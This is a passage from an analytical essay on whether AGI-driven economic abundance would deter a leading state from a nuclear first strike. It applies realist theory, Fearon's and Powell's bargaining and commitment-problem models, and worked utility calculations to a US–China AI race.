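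Realists start from the premise that states are insecure because no authority stands above them. A victory of the kind Aschenbrenner has in mind would change that. According to Rendall and colleagues, a state that gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence could move international relations from anarchy to hierarchy. As the new authority, it would no longer need to worry about other states' relative gains. That prospect gives a security-minded leader more reason to seek a monopoly and rival states more reason to prevent one.

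Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation that the United States set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. These statements are weak evidence of what a president would risk in a nuclear crisis, but they show that at least one government describes AI as a contest for relative power as well as a source of prosperity. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence.

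Other analysts are more cautious about how much power AGI would bring. *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes ways the United States or China might gain or lose geopolitical influence as AGI develops. If leading in AI can reduce a state's influence as well as increase it, a government that cares only about rank cannot assume that a lead will secure its position.

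### What voters want from a deal with a rival

Survey experiments offer some evidence about whether people prefer their country to gain more in total or to gain more than another country. In one published in 2017, Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim described trade policies to a sample of Americans and varied whether Americans and people in the partner country gained or lost. Respondents favoured whatever was best for Americans rather than trying to maximise the total gain. Those who saw trade as a competition between countries tended to prefer a policy that helped Americans and hurt the partner over one that helped both.

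The last result weakens the argument from abundance, because these respondents chose a relative gain over a mutual one. But only some people answered this way, and their answers depended on whether they saw the other country as a competitor. A long period of shared growth might therefore weaken the preference, while a race for AGI would probably strengthen it.

The experiment differs greatly from a decision about nuclear war. Respondents gave up nothing and faced no retaliation, whereas a leader who launched a first strike would risk millions of lives. A voter who enjoys seeing a trading partner lose jobs might still be horrified by the idea of losing a city to keep that partner poor.

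### How much the number of rivals matters

Duncan Snidal challenged the realist view in 1991 by pointing out that states rarely have only one rival. When only two states matter, a deal that helps one more is a relative loss for the other, so a state that cares about relative gains may reject a profitable deal because its rival would gain more. But if one of ten countries refuses to trade because its partner would gain slightly more, the other nine may trade among themselves and leave it behind. A state with many rivals that cares about its overall position therefore has reason to accept deals in which it gains less than its partner.

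Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, replied that analyses like Snidal's depend on two implicit and inaccurate assumptions, so political scientists have not settled the point. Even if Snidal is right, his argument may offer little help here, because the United States and China are the main competitors for AGI, and he finds that relative gains obstruct cooperation most when there are only two rivals.

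A leader who cared about their country's rank and not its wealth would still have a reason to avoid a first strike, but only if retaliation were likely. If the United States attacked China and lost ten cities in return, it might end up ahead of China but behind states that had stayed out of the war, and such a leader would have to count that as a defeat.

### When force is cheap

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that whether states pursue absolute or relative gains depends on the constraints they face. For years scholars had treated the difference as one of preference. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* explains Powell's argument by comparing states to firms. Economists assume that firms maximise profit under both perfect competition and monopoly, and attribute differences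 in their behaviour to their circumstances.

The states in Powell's model care only about their own wealth. They first decide whether to cooperate economically, and later one of them may use force against the other. If fighting costs little, a state that gained more from cooperation may attack, so its partner, foreseeing this, refuses to cooperate. If fighting is so costly that neither would attack, a state has no reason to mind its partner gaining more. An essay on E-IR, an international relations website, also concludes that cooperation is feasible when war is costly but unlikely when it costs little.

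A simplified example, not Powell's own, illustrates this. Suppose a deal would give one state 60% of two rivals' combined wealth and the other 40%, while the winner of a war would take everything that survives. Because military advantages compound, assume each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its wealth, which gives the richer state about a 69% chance. If war destroyed 5% of the total, the richer state could expect about 66% of the original wealth, compared with 60% under the deal. If war destroyed half, it could expect only about 35%.

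| Share of total wealth that war destroys | Richer state's share if it keeps the peace | Its expected share of the original total if it attacks | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 66% | Yes |
| 13% | 60% | 60% | Roughly break-even |
| 50% | 60% | 35% | No |

A poorer state that put its survival first would refuse the deal if it expected war to destroy only 5%, because accepting would expose it to a 69% chance of being conquered. It could safely accept if it expected war to destroy half, even though the deal gave its rival more.

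Multiplying all the wealth in this example by a thousand would leave the break-even point at about 13%, provided that war destroyed the same fraction of it. If the damage instead stayed at a fixed amount while the economy grew, abundance could make war more tempting, because the damage would be a smaller fraction of the whole. The example also assumes that the richer state values every unit of wealth equally. If extra wealth mattered less to it, as Drexler supposes, a 31% chance of losing everything would deter it even from a war that destroyed very little.

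Scholars often use the prisoner's dilemma to explain how cooperation can survive among rivals. In the blog's version, each side loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Over three rounds, each side would lose 3 if both always cooperated and 15 if both always defected, so cooperating has large long-run benefits. But this assumes both players survive to the next round. If one can eliminate the other, in the blog's words, "There isn't a second time; there are just dead bodies." A successful disarming strike would leave the victim unable to punish the attacker later, which would remove much of the attacker's reason to cooperate now.

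According to the same post, Powell added in a 1994 article that scholars had been mistaking effects for causes. How much a state worries about relative gains depends on how secure it is, which depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence. Whether a leader would accept a large absolute gain therefore depends partly on how vulnerable the leader would feel afterwards.

### What economic size buys against a nuclear-armed state

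If Powell is right, nuclear weapons should make states worry less about who is richer, because they make war between nuclear states ruinous. James Fearon develops this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Until nuclear weapons existed, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's population, so survival depended on the relative size of armies and of the economies that supported them. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy cities without first winning on the battlefield, so a weak state that has them can inflict terrible losses on a strong one.

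Fearon uses North Korea as an example. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. In an earlier age, it would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another great power. Today its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and America's far larger arsenal has not noticeably helped Washington make the Kim regime give up its weapons. Fearon concludes that even massive growth from AGI would not allow a state to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

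North Korea is a less clear test than this suggests. Fearon notes that Seoul is close enough to the border to be dangerously exposed to a conventional missile barrage, which would deter an invasion even without nuclear weapons. North Korea also survived for more than half a century after the 1953 Korean War armistice with either no tested bomb or only a few, and it has had a defence treaty with China since 1961. The case shows that a very poor state can live beside much richer enemies, but it is harder to say how much of its safety comes from nuclear weapons alone.

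Fearon compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him, so he can outbid richer opponents. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize marginal territory, and that nuclear war becomes more likely when both sides care intensely about a place such as Taiwan.

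He thinks these conditions will last because a disarming strike would involve thousands of steps that nobody could test together, so even AGI could not reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. Even a perfect missile shield would not make the attacker safe, because a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. It could also hide missile submarines in large lakes such as Baikal or Qinghai, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces.

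Fearon therefore considers a premeditated first strike unlikely. Besides the technical obstacles, he thinks leaders would rarely judge the political and military benefits worth the risk. He sees more danger in the kind of crisis that Rendall and colleagues fear, in which each side expects the other to strike.

Fearon's argument weakens the realist case in one respect. If a rival cannot turn extra wealth into the power to conquer or coerce a nuclear-armed state, the leading state can let it grow rich without much danger. But the same argument implies that a successful first strike would be valuable to a leading state that wanted control. That state might produce 90% of the world's output and still be unable to give orders to Moscow or Beijing, mainly because of their nuclear arsenals, and destroying those arsenals would turn its economic lead into dominance.

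### Whether defence can make unequal wealth safe

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler answers the security worry by asserting that states can achieve stable defence despite unequal resources and that, within the limits of economic and technological possibility, one actor's resources need not threaten another's security. He calls this subject central to whether his hopeful outcomes are possible, but he does not argue for the claim and leaves the subject for further work. He also grants that competition over resources is only one cause of conflict, alongside religion, ethnicity, grievance and security threats, and that its effects would persist even if the competition disappeared.

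The claim holds only if protection is much cheaper than attack. Suppose the leader has 90% of the world's resources and the laggard has 10%, and each spends the same fraction on the contest. The leader then spends nine times as much on attack as the laggard spends on defence, so the laggard is safe only if each dollar of protection defeats more than nine dollars of attacking equipment. Netting, decoys and quiet submarines might meet that standard. If the laggard had only 1% and the leader 99%, each dollar of protection would have to defeat more than 99 dollars of attacking equipment. Pimpale's argument about falling hardware costs gives reason to doubt that such an advantage would last.

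A missile shield around the leader's cities would also make its own first strike safer, so whether a shield counts as defence depends on who has it. Drexler's answer to the realists therefore works best if AI makes nuclear forces easier to hide and protect, and worst if it makes missiles easier to intercept.

### What happens when deterrence weakens

Powell's result is a problem for the argument from abundance. While both sides can retaliate, war would be so destructive that the leader has little reason to care who gains more, and it can be generous. But fear of retaliation already deters the leader from attacking in that situation, so the prospect of abundance isn't needed. If AI let the leader disarm its rival reliably and with little harm to itself, the leader would need another reason for restraint. Relative gains would also matter most then, however, because either side might soon be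 able to use a surplus to destroy the other.

In Powell's model, abundance still gives the leader more to lose by fighting when a strike might work but could easily fail. Realists can accept this because wealth pays for the power they think states want. Abundance would restrain the leader less if retaliation killed many people but left the leader's advantage in AI intact.

The laggard would see the same weakening of deterrence and would have its own reason to doubt the leader's generosity. Gifts of medicine and cheap energy would make its people richer without making its weapons harder to destroy. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has suggested sharing power as well as benefits, but a leading state of the kind realists describe would be more reluctant to share power than anything else.

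## The case that a weaker state cannot trust a promised share

Suppose the leader offers the laggard 40% of an economy that is about to grow a thousandfold, and sincerely intends to pay. Ten years later, the leader's superintelligent systems can find and destroy every missile the laggard has. No court can force the leader to keep paying, and the laggard can no longer threaten it. If the laggard foresees this, it may decide to fight while its missiles are still a threat.

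Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side will later have a reason and the power to break it. The problem can arise even if both governments want only wealth and safety, don't care about rank, and know that a war would be disastrous.

### Why some deal should beat war

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when they know war is wasteful. The two sides could have agreed beforehand to whatever outcome the war produced and avoided the destruction.

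He illustrates this with two players who can keep $100 if they agree how to divide it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. They could take $50 each, or $65 and $35.

The same reasoning works for states. Suppose state A would win a war against its rival B with probability p, and the war would do damage equal to a fraction a of what is at stake to A and a fraction b to B. If neither likes gambling, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. A more destructive war widens the range, so two nuclear-armed states should have many possible deals to choose from.

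The argument assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over, which seems untrue of goods such as dominance or Taiwan. But Fearon doubts that indivisible goods cause many wars, because states can compensate each other with money, link one dispute to another, or take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did with construction contracts. He thinks that when governments refuse to divide something, the reason usually lies in domestic politics. If so, abundance should help, because a richer leading state can offer more compensation. Nationalism could still stop a government from accepting it.

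Fearon gives two better explanations for why rational states fight. One is that each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to exaggerate both. The other is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both governments know everything about each other.

### How a shift in power defeats the deal

Fearon argued that a common explanation of preventive war, that a declining state attacks because it expects its rival to attack later, is incomplete. A later war would also be wasteful, so the rising state should prefer to bargain then. It also does not want to be attacked now, while it is weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions.

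A rising state cannot bind itself to keep offering its rival the same terms. Once it is stronger it can demand more, and its rival will give way because fighting would be worse. In Fearon's account, the declining state therefore fears the peace it will have to accept, rather than a future attack. In his example of the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had conquered Saudi Arabia after Kuwait, but it would have had great leverage over the United States, which relied on oil.

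Without planning an invasion, an AGI leader could tell the laggard to close its AI laboratories, then to give up a disputed territory, then to accept inspectors at its missile bases. The laggard might expect to lose less by accepting each demand than by fighting over it.

In Fearon's model, this problem arises even when each state understands the other's motives perfectly and knows that the other would like to avoid war. He applies the model to 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have wished to promise not to press too hard in the Balkans once it was stronger, but nobody could have enforced such a promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

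*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) works out how much a rising state can credibly promise a declining one. The rising state can hand over everything available today. In later periods it will keep at least as much as it could then win by fighting, so it can promise only the rest. The declining state attacks if these two amounts together are worth less to it than fighting now.

For states that care almost as much about the future as about the present, the condition for war becomes D(1 − d) > d, where D is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning from one period to the next and d is the fraction of the stakes that war destroys. If war would destroy 20% of the stakes, a fall of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If it would destroy half, even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat would not lead to war.

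The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. A state that loses 60 percentage points over 20 periods loses three per period, and its rival can compensate it for each loss as it happens. People who accept this theory worry about AGI because it might cause a large and rapid shift in power.

### What growth does to the problem

Powell assumes that the amount to be divided stays the same. The following example, which is not his, adds growth.

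Suppose output is 1 today and Q in every later period, and the laggard values each period half as much as the one before. The weights on the later periods (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) add up to 1, so all output is worth 1 + Q to the laggard today. If it fights now, it expects to win half of this, less war costs equal to a tenth of the total, so fighting is worth 0.4 × (1 + Q).

If the laggard keeps the peace, the leader can give it at most today's entire output, which is worth 1. Later it will be too weak to extract anything, so peace is worth at most 1 to the laggard, however much the economy grows.

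| Later output (Q) | Value of peace, at most | Value of fighting if war costs 0.1 | Value of fighting if war costs 0.4 | Value of fighting if war costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 400 | 100 | 0 |

With war costs of 0.1 and no growth, peace is worth 1 to the laggard and fighting 0.8, so it accepts the deal. If output grows a thousandfold, fighting is worth about 400 and the laggard attacks. The leader cannot prevent this by offering more now, because today's entire output is tiny compared with what the laggard expects to lose. Even growth of just over 50% would be enough to make the laggard attack.

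If war costs reach 0.5, the laggard expects to gain nothing by fighting, so it keeps the peace however much output grows. Nuclear retaliation may well raise costs that high. But in the example, when output grows a thousandfold, war costs of 0.4 no longer deter the laggard, and only costs above about 0.499 would. A laggard might therefore attack if it believed it could avoid full retaliation.

These results depend on how the example treats wealth and destruction. It assumes linear utility, so a thousand times as much output is worth a thousand times as much to the laggard. Diminishing marginal utility reduces the temptation to fight but does not remove it. Suppose the laggard's wealth must quadruple to double in value, and that a war gives it an even chance of either 80% of output or nothing. Fighting is then worth about 15 at thousandfold growth, while peace is still worth 1. A state that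 expects to receive none of the extra riches cannot take reassurance from Drexler's point that they matter less and less.

War costs also scale with output in the example. If they were fixed, growth would make fighting more tempting, as in the earlier example of two rivals dividing their combined wealth.

The assumption that the laggard can extract nothing later is the easiest to dispute. In Powell's theory, a leader can credibly promise the laggard as much as a war would cost the leader. Suppose the laggard's surviving missiles would make a war cost the leader 40% of output. The laggard can then expect up to 40% of later output, which makes peace worth 401 at thousandfold growth, slightly more than fighting. If a war would cost the leader only 10%, peace is worth 101 and the laggard fights.

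A laggard that keeps its second-strike capability can therefore trust a promised share much more than one that will lose it, because it can inflict heavy damage on a leader that breaks the promise. The commitment problem Fearon described in 1995 would be much less severe if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, as he argues it will in his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, and most severe if AI makes disarming strikes practical, which Pimpale argues is possible.

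### Why a longer future can favour war

*Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) showed that a longer future can favour war, although the prospect of future dealings can also help rivals cooperate, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If an advantage over an opponent today carries over to tomorrow, the rewards of winning a war compound. A state that settles peacefully gives up the chance of a permanent advantage.

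The laggard in the example behaves this way even without growth. With Q equal to 1 and war costs of 0.1, it prefers peace if it values each period half as much as the one before, but prefers to fight if it values each period more than 60% as much. At 90%, fighting is worth 4 and peace at most 1. A far-sighted government has more reason to attack than a short-sighted one because it gives more weight to the years of subordination.

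*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) tested a similar theory in a laboratory and found that open conflict became more likely as the future became more important. The experiment shows that people can reason this way, but no laboratory can reproduce the fear of nuclear retaliation, which would make any government less willing to take the risk.

Compounding rewards would also tempt the leader to strike. In the growth model Davidson describes, a larger economy grows faster, so a leader that crippled its main rival early might stay ahead for good. The prospect of vast wealth gives the leader more to lose from a failed strike, as the abundance argument holds, but it also makes a successful strike more valuable.

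### Why sharing benefits may not be enough

Owen Cotton-Barratt applies Fearon's theory to AI in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the blog Strange Cities. By "AI takeoff" he means a period in which AI automates scientific and technological research, so military technology changes much faster than it does now. He expects the risk of nuclear war to rise in this period for two reasons. First, there may be no peaceful arrangement that every state has an interest in maintaining, which he calls "fundamental instability". Second, leaders may fail to reach such an arrangement even if one exists, which he calls "failure to navigate".

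His main example of fundamental instability is a commitment problem. States mostly keep their promises today because they will have to deal with one another again, and a state that started a nuclear war would face retaliation. A state that got far ahead, especially with technologies its rivals did not know about, might be able to take control of the world and prevent anyone from punishing it. A rival that foresaw this might see no better option than to start a war first, perhaps even before the leader had built the weapon it feared.

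Cotton-Barratt also expects rapid progress to make states hide more from one another. A state might be unable to demonstrate a secret weapon without giving its rivals a chance to learn how to counter it. If it kept the weapon secret, its rivals would overestimate their own strength and might refuse a deal they would otherwise have accepted. A government might also wrongly believe that its rival was about to gain an insurmountable lead, and attack to prevent it.

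Leaders could fail to find a peaceful arrangement because they were under great stress and had no similar situation to learn from. Some might refuse a good offer because they thought they deserved a better one. Others might reject any limit on national sovereignty, even if the alternative was war. Cotton-Barratt hopes moral revulsion at starting a nuclear war would restrain them, but does not want to count on it.

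He thinks the benefits of AI are large enough that some division of them should look clearly better than war to everyone. This is close to Drexler's argument, and he thanks Drexler for drawing his attention to many of these points. But he wants states to share power as well as benefits. Many people and institutions value power for its own sake, so a purely material share might not satisfy them.

Fearon and Powell suggest another reason to share power with the laggard, which is that power would help it protect the rest of its share. The leader could stop giving it medicine and cheap energy at any time, but a laggard with its own advanced AI systems, or some control over the leader's, could act if the leader broke its promise.

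The leader would have a similar worry about handing over such power. Fearon writes that Finland refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, which Stalin seems to have wanted to help defend Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a costly war. A leader might fear that a laggard would use shared AI systems to demand a larger share, or to catch up with the leader and overtake it.

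Powell's analysis suggests that this need not prevent a deal. If each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the two sides can keep adjusting their bargain without fighting. A single concession is certain to cause a war only if it raises the recipient's chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the stakes that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the stakes, that is about 11 percentage points. Handing over a complete AGI system could have an effect that large. Supplying chips in instalments might not, although a few more chips could matter a great deal if they took the laggard past a critical threshold.

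Cotton-Barratt suggests several remedies, including treaties arbitrated by trusted AI systems, but he expects the danger to arrive before such systems are good enough. He thinks a lasting slowdown in AI progress would help, which fits Powell's finding that rapid shifts in power are more dangerous than slow ones. A temporary pause might make matters worse if progress was faster afterwards, or if some states kept working in secret. He is not confident in any estimate of the overall risk, and he cannot tell whether nuclear war, misaligned AI or permanent totalitarian rule is the greatest danger from AI.

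### Why a race could invite an attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons for rivals to attack whoever is winning. Those who want the United States to race believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If China and Russia believe this too, they will regard an American project as a threat to their survival.

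A rival would have to act before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman do not think it would begin with an all-out nuclear attack, since American retaliation could be as bad for the rival as American superintelligence. It might instead use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a few tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. The United States might not respond with nuclear weapons, because it would also want to avoid a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

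They identify three conditions under which a state could race without a serious risk of war, and doubt that any would hold.

- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do. But in that case they are not racing, and the leader has no need to race either.
- The leader hides its progress. A project on this scale would be hard to hide, because it would use a great deal of energy, disrupt supply chains and employ many researchers whom rivals could watch.
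- Its rivals think they have a good chance of winning the race themselves. The race would then be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

Espionage leaves the leader with a similar dilemma. Rivals who can steal its AI models can keep pace and erase its lead, but blocking the theft gives them a stronger motive to attack. Tighter security might also force the leader to concentrate its work at fewer sites, which would make the project more vulnerable to a single strike.

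*The Manhattan Trap* assumes that governments put survival first and regard being at an enemy's mercy as the worst possible outcome. The argument depends heavily on this assumption. In the worked example, the threat of retaliation deters the laggard because peace is still worth something to it. If being at an enemy's mercy were as bad as destruction, a government would have nothing to lose by attacking.

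Few people would find subjugation and annihilation equally bad. West Germany was under foreign occupation after 1945, and within two decades it was richer than it had ever been. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. But rulers who expected to lose office, and perhaps their lives, might judge differently from the people they governed, and a weaker state could not know how the dominant state would treat it.

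Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if the other did. In their invented example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state then does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. But a state that thought winning the race was worth 12 rather than 2 would have a reason to race even against a rival that held back.

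### Reasons to doubt that a laggard would attack

Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are among those who consider it most likely, while Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider it much less likely. Their RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examines which variables make states more likely to start a preventive war and applies them to the development of AGI.

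One of these variables is what leaders believe. In his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarized the RAND research as finding that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He thought this put AI policy experts in a trap, because explaining to governments how much AI could change the world might make an attack more likely.

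The argument from abundance works only if the leading state believes the forecast of vast growth. But a weaker state that believes the same forecast will also see how much it stands to lose if the leader doesn't share. Convincing both governments could therefore make the weaker state more desperate, even as it makes the leader more cautious.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a laggard would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's AI programme. Missiles could destroy data centres, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. A laggard might also be able to catch up through espionage, which would be far safer than war.

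The same authors think governments might still risk nuclear war in some circumstances, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. A government might do so to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn into a war more easily if both sides thought they were racing to build superintelligence.

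The leader may therefore have some protection at first. If Pimpale is right that a laggard must act early, the laggard may miss its chance because it does not yet take the threat seriously. The dangerous period begins when the laggard does take it seriously, and ends when the leader's programme is too widely dispersed or too well defended to destroy. How long that period lasts depends partly on how closely the laggard is watching the leader.

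According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, China will watch American AI closely, and American security is probably too weak to stop it. China's fears should therefore match the real danger fairly well. But influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might recognise the danger late.

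A laggard also needs some prospect of success. The worked example assumes that fighting would win it half of the world's output on average, but an attack on American data centres would not win China that share. At best, it would delay the leader and preserve the existing balance for a few years. If the leader could rebuild quickly, the laggard would have risked nuclear war for very little. Governments have nevertheless started wars with poor prospects because they thought waiting would be worse, as Japan's did in 1941.

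### How the laggard's fear becomes the leader's

A leader that wants no more than its share might still strike first if it expected the laggard to attack. In the argument from abundance, the alternative to a first strike is a secure and prosperous peace, but the leader does not have that option if the laggard is likely to attack anyway.

Suppose the leader expects to have 100 units of wealth if the peace lasts, 70 on average if it strikes first and 20 if the laggard does. If it is sure that the laggard will stay peaceful, it waits. If the laggard attacks with probability q, waiting is worth 100 − 80q, so striking first is better once q exceeds 37.5%. Multiplying all three amounts by a thousand leaves this threshold unchanged. The leader's wealth is at risk whether it strikes or waits, so being rich does not by itself favour waiting. Diminishing marginal utility would change the threshold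 but could not remove it, provided the leader would rather strike first than be struck.

If the laggard thinks the leader may attack out of fear, it has another reason to attack, which gives the leader more to fear. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he compared it to an armed homeowner facing an armed burglar. Both might prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

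Fearon describes a harder case, in which two gunslingers would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. He shows that states are in this position when attacking first, instead of being attacked, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined war costs. Powell treats this as another sudden shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. In his model, if war destroys 20% of the stakes, no peace between patient states is stable once attacking first, instead of being attacked, raises the chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half the stakes, no first-strike advantage is large enough to rule out a stable peace.

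Fearon and Powell both give reasons not to exaggerate the danger. Fearon found that even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently thought striking first was a great advantage, they did not conclude that someone was bound to attack. They had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often raises the risk of war by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep. He also thinks that if two states want to attack only because each expects the other to, they should be able to avoid war by talking. Powell argued in 1989 that rational adversaries would not fall into Schelling's spiral.

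These reassurances are weaker for a leader and laggard in an AI race. Military technology might change so quickly that the two states could learn little about the new weapons from years of peace under the old ones. Talking would also achieve less, because the laggard would have a real motive to attack and the leader would be right to fear it. That motive would disappear only if the laggard's expectations of peace changed, and describing its intentions honestly would not remove it.

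The danger also depends on how much the leader would lose if the laggard attacked. If the leader had spread out and protected its data centres so that it would keep 60 units after an attack, instead of 20, it would gain by striking first only if it thought the chance of an attack was above 75%. A leader that would lose less in an attack could wait, even if it did not trust the laggard.

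## How much risk of retaliation a rich state would accept

A leader who strikes first is gambling, and abundance raises both the prize and the possible loss. The fact that a rich state has more to lose therefore does not settle whether it would strike. A short calculation gives the chance of failure above which a leader would no longer prefer to strike. This threshold depends heavily on how the leader values extra wealth and how bad ruin would be.

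### The acceptable failure risk

Let p be the probability that a strike fails and brings ruinous retaliation. If U stands for the value, or utility, that the leader places on an outcome, the strike is worth (1 − p) × U(win) + p × U(ruin). The leader prefers to strike if this is more than U(no strike). The two are equal when p reaches

p* = [U(win) − U(no strike)] / [U(win) − U(ruin)]

The acceptable failure risk, p*, is what the leader gains by winning instead of holding back, divided by the difference in value between winning and ruin. A leader with a p* of 20% would strike if they put the chance of failure at 15%, but not if they put it at 25%.

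Suppose world output is Q, which equals 1 today, and the leader and the laggard each have half. A successful strike gives the leader 0.9Q, and sharing leaves it with 0.5Q, as in Drexler's example in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. A failed strike leaves it with 0.05, a tenth of what it has today, no matter how much Q would have grown.

With logarithmic utility and no growth, the numerator is ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and the denominator is ln(0.9/0.05), or 2.89, so the leader would accept a failure risk of about 20%. If output grows a thousandfold, the numerator stays at 0.59 because the winner's share is still 1.8 times the equal share. The denominator rises to 9.80 because the leader has much more to lose, and the acceptable risk drops to 6%.

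The table repeats the calculation for other ways of valuing wealth, using the index of relative risk aversion on which logarithmic utility scores 1.

| How the leader values wealth | No growth (Q = 1) | Thousandfold growth (Q = 1,000) | Thousandfold growth, if ruin also leaves 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: every unit adds the same value (index 0) | 47% | 44% | 47% |
| Logarithmic: every doubling adds the same value (index 1) | 20% | 6.0% | 20% |
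| Index 1.4, as in American cost-benefit guidelines | 12% | 0.54% | 12% |
| U = −1/c, where c is wealth: each doubling adds half as much value as the last (index 2) | 4.7% | 0.0044% | 4.7% |
| Only rank matters | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Abundance barely changes the decision of a leader whose utility is linear in wealth. In today's economy, ruin would already deprive the leader of nearly everything they could win, and a thousandfold expansion would only move that share slightly closer to 100%. The argument from abundance therefore depends on diminishing marginal utility, at least when the wealth arrives whether or not the leader strikes.

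The last row gives dominance a value of 1, equality 0.5 and ruin 0. Growth doesn't change these values, so the threshold stays at a 50% chance of failure. A leader who cared more about dominance, and valued equality at only 0.2, would accept up to an 80% chance of failure whether the world was poor or rich.

If military planners promised a 95% chance of destroying every enemy warhead, the remaining 5% risk would be below the 6% threshold, so a leader with logarithmic utility would still strike despite the thousandfold expansion. A leader with an index of 1.4 would not come close to striking.

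A leader who would accept at most a 0.0044% risk of retaliation, or about one chance in 22,500, would in practice never strike for wealth, because no government could show that an operation it had never rehearsed was that reliable. If the threshold were 20%, a confident general might persuade a president that the risk was lower than that.

The leading state also acts on the risk it believes it faces, which may be very different from the actual risk. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is stronger. One side might also enter a confrontation unaware that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Even a state that accepts only a small risk of retaliation might therefore strike if its planners mistake a 30% chance of failure for a 3% one.

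### If a rich state could recover from ruin

The table's final column changes only the assumption about a failed strike, which now leaves the leader with 0.05Q instead of 0.05. If output grows a thousandfold, the ruined leader still has 50 units, 100 times what it has today. In every row, the acceptable risk is the same as it was before growth.

This happens because, under each of these utility functions, the choice depends only on the ratios between outcomes. If the payoffs from winning, sharing and ruin all become a thousand times larger, the choice stays the same. The fall from 20% to 6% therefore comes entirely from assuming that retaliation would destroy the leader's future wealth as well as its present wealth.

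The truth may lie between these two cases. If a failed strike left the leader with 5 units, ten times what it has now, its threshold under logarithmic utility would be about 11%. Much depends on whether an automated economy could recover from retaliation, and whether the leader would think the recovery made up for the deaths.

### If peace is better, or worse, than an equal share

The calculation so far assumes that a leading state that does not strike splits the world's output equally with its rival. Suppose it could keep 80% by growing faster. Under logarithmic utility, with thousandfold growth, its acceptable failure risk would fall from 6% to about 1.2%, because winning a war would raise its share only from 80% to 90%.

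Raising the leader's peaceful share in this way cuts the threshold fivefold, compared with a factor of about 3.4 for the thousandfold expansion. It also lowers the threshold for a leader with linear utility, from 44% to 11%. A leader whose marginal utility falls little as its wealth grows has more reason to wait if it expects to win peacefully than if it expects to become rich.

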